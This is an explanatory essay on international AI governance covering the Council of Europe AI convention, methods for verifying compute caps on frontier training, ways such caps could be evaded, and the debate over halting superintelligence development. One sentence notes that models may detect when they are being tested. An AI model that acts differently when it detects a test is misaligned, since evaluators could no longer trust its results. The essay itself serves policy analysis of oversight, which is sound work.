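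Asking companies the same questions makes it easier to compare them and to notice an evasive answer. But participation is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose, and the OECD does not audit their answers. Public health has a similar problem. According to *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, critics routinely challenge governments' reports on their own readiness for epidemics, because governments can manipulate them. The article recommends combining such reports with independent review, which the G7 process lacks.

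The Council of Europe's AI convention would impose legal duties on states to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had 21 signatories by June 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced when Albania signed. The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Israel and the European Union, but not China or India.

The treaty enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, have ratified it and three more months have passed. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so none of the three required member states had ratified yet. No EU country has signed in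 its own name, so the three will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, which signed between September 2024 and May 2025.

The convention also has wide exemptions. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It does not cover national defence. It leaves out research and development, unless tests of a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training a dangerous frontier model could fall under any of these exemptions.

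Each state chooses between applying the convention's principles directly to private companies and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU will apply the principles through its existing AI Act, so ratification may change little for companies there. SecurityWeek reported that Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law called the principles "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that they raised serious questions about legal certainty and enforcement.

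Once the treaty is in force, each party must have an independent body to oversee compliance at home, and the parties will monitor how the treaty is working through a Conference of the Parties. They will have difficulty discussing the most sensitive uses of AI at its meetings. Under an EU text published by EU Monitor, the European Commission must not discuss or take positions on national security activities there.

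The convention may prove useful against abuses such as discriminatory decisions by public authorities, and governments could add protocols later, as they did with the ozone treaty. But it was not meant to limit the capabilities of AI models, and calling it the first binding AI treaty can mislead people about how much it would control.

### What inspectors could check

Most proposals for verifying a limit on frontier AI start with chips. Software is easy to copy and hide, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to confirm both that declared computing is what its owner claims and that nobody is doing undeclared computing elsewhere. This early RAND working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and has not been formally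 peer reviewed.

The simplest check is to count chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who would visit data centres, record the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This could begin immediately if governments allowed it. Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to their signals. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make a different machine answer in the chip's place.

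Once the chips have been found, inspectors would still need to check what they are being used for. The data centre would keep a record of its work, and inspectors would rerun a sample of it on a separate computer to see whether the results matched. They would also check that the declared jobs add up to all the computing the chips could have done. Both sides would have to trust the inspectors' computer, because the sample might include valuable code or parts of a secret model.

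Another approach is to make forbidden training impractical. When chips train a model together, they constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's answers are short text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables and watch the site, but not read any code.

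Governments may also want to test each other's models. The host could run the tests in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved and reveals only the result. Inspectors would then need proof that the model they had tested was the one in use. Even if this process worked perfectly, the tests themselves would still have weaknesses, such as models being able to detect that they are being tested.

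Baker and colleagues combine such methods into six layers, each of which could eventually provide separate evidence.

| Layer | What it could reveal | What is missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A detailed record of each chip's work | Protection against tampering by a state or a supplier. Older chips may need replacing |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Work that does not match the declared job | Suitable devices, and proven methods of analysing the traffic |
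| Sensors for power use and similar signals | More activity than the owner declared | Reliable estimates of the power each kind of job should use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Secret projects or false records | Confidence that staff will come forward, and protection for them |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | A dependable way to detect lies |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and projects | Evidence that a government can show to others |

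Staff are the most immediately available source of information, because governments can interview them without new hardware. A large secret project would need many people, and any of them could report it. How well this works depends on how many of them know the truth and how loyal or frightened they are. The method could be least effective in countries that punish leaks severely, because staff there may say nothing, and these are the countries where other governments most need it.

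The technical layers will take longer to develop. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round them until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods they reviewed need years of work, although they think one type of secure add-on for existing chips could take less than two. Physical access can often make up for missing technology, but a government that might accept a sealed sensor could refuse to let foreign inspectors into its most valuable data centres.

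That reluctance is understandable, since inspections could expose commercial or military secrets. Baker and colleagues also warn that the same system could concentrate power, particularly if whoever monitors the chips can also switch them off. They recommend monitoring only very large amounts of computing and requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### A cap of 10^26 operations

Suppose governments agreed that nobody may use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Belfield described this figure in 2024 as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, but here it would be a limit. By his figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that limit.

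A chip running at about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, which was introduced in 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days. A developer would need roughly 29,000 such chips to reach the cap in that time, or half as many if the chips were twice as fast.

This would be hard to do secretly in one place. At a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, 29,000 would cost around $900 million. At 700 watts each, they would draw about 20 megawatts before cooling. Many steps in making such chips involve only one to three companies, Belfield notes, so an order of that size should be visible in sales records.

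It is harder to tell whether the owner is breaking the rule, because a company may use an equally large data centre to serve customers. A site with 50,000 chips has 5 million chip-days available in 100 days, and reaching the cap takes 2.9 million. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 80% of the time, 1 million chip-days remain unexplained. That is only about a third of the cap, but three such sites working together could just reach it, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained time across a whole country.

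Spreading the work across more sites or more time would weaken the cap further. A developer could divide the 29,000 chips among six sites of about 5,000 each, or use 2,900 chips for 1,000 days. Training across distant sites is harder, but researchers are making it easier. Scher and Thiergart expect large training runs to stay in a few big data centres as long as they are legal, and to spread out once they are illegal. Frontier training is therefore easy to detect today partly because developers have no reason to hide it.

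Better algorithms pose a different problem, because they can bring a dangerous model well below the cap. If new methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a tenth, a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need 10^25, and a developer could train it with 2,900 chips in 100 days. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would bring smaller data centres under inspection, since 290 chips could reach a cap of 10^24 in the same time.

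The rule would also have to define training. Developers improve a model after its first, largest round of training, and can get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer. If the cap covered only the first round, they could move more of the work to later stages. Baker and colleagues note more generally that inspectors can confirm that a developer followed a technical rule without knowing whether the rule prevents the harm that worries governments.

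### The dispute over limits

The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers the risk of human extinction from AI unacceptably high. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The treaty would stop progress towards it, possibly for decades, until developers could proceed safely.

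A council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement. It would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so developers could not lawfully train another model on that scale. They could keep using existing models.

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, which is why the limit is so low. But they would reach 10^22 in about 18 days, so the chip limit alone could not catch every run that needed approval.

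The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because they would undermine any cap. This is probably the hardest part of the plan to accept. Research is harder to inspect than chips, since an idea may exist only in a researcher's head or on a laptop. Enforcement would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, and governments could misuse such powers against legitimate science.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, harm parts of the industry, end the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They argue that continuing the race is worse, but accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Their case depends heavily on how likely one thinks extinction is. They cite many experts who put the probability at around 10%, but such figures are personal judgements that nobody can test in advance.

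Others want to control the pace of development without a long halt. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a more limited case in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Neither company can deliver global cooperation, which depends on governments.

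The American government would rather rely on its technological lead than accept international limits, and there is a serious argument for doing so. Scher and Thiergart write that an agreement might be unnecessary, at least for a while, if export controls kept advanced chips from rivals and companies guarded their models well enough. Washington could then control frontier AI through domestic law. But this would require strict rules at home and better security than companies had in 2024, when Belfield wrote that none could reliably stop criminal gangs or malicious insiders. The lead may also be short. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

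According to Baker and colleagues, China retreated from stricter domestic proposals amid arguments that failing to develop AI would be the greatest threat to its security. Beijing also has reason for caution because a cap that left existing chips in place could preserve the large American advantage in computing power.

Each government can therefore point to the other as a reason not to accept limits. Better verification would partly answer this objection, because neither would have to rely on the other's word, but a government that wants to stay ahead would still have a reason to refuse.

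Political will can change quickly after a shock. Baker and colleagues recall that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 both led to rapid cooperation, in the first case between bitter rivals. Secure chips and trusted inspection computers take years to develop, so they recommend starting now by funding research, running voluntary pilots and hiring experts to try to defeat the devices. If governments wait for a crisis to begin this work, they will have to rely on site visits, interviews and spies.
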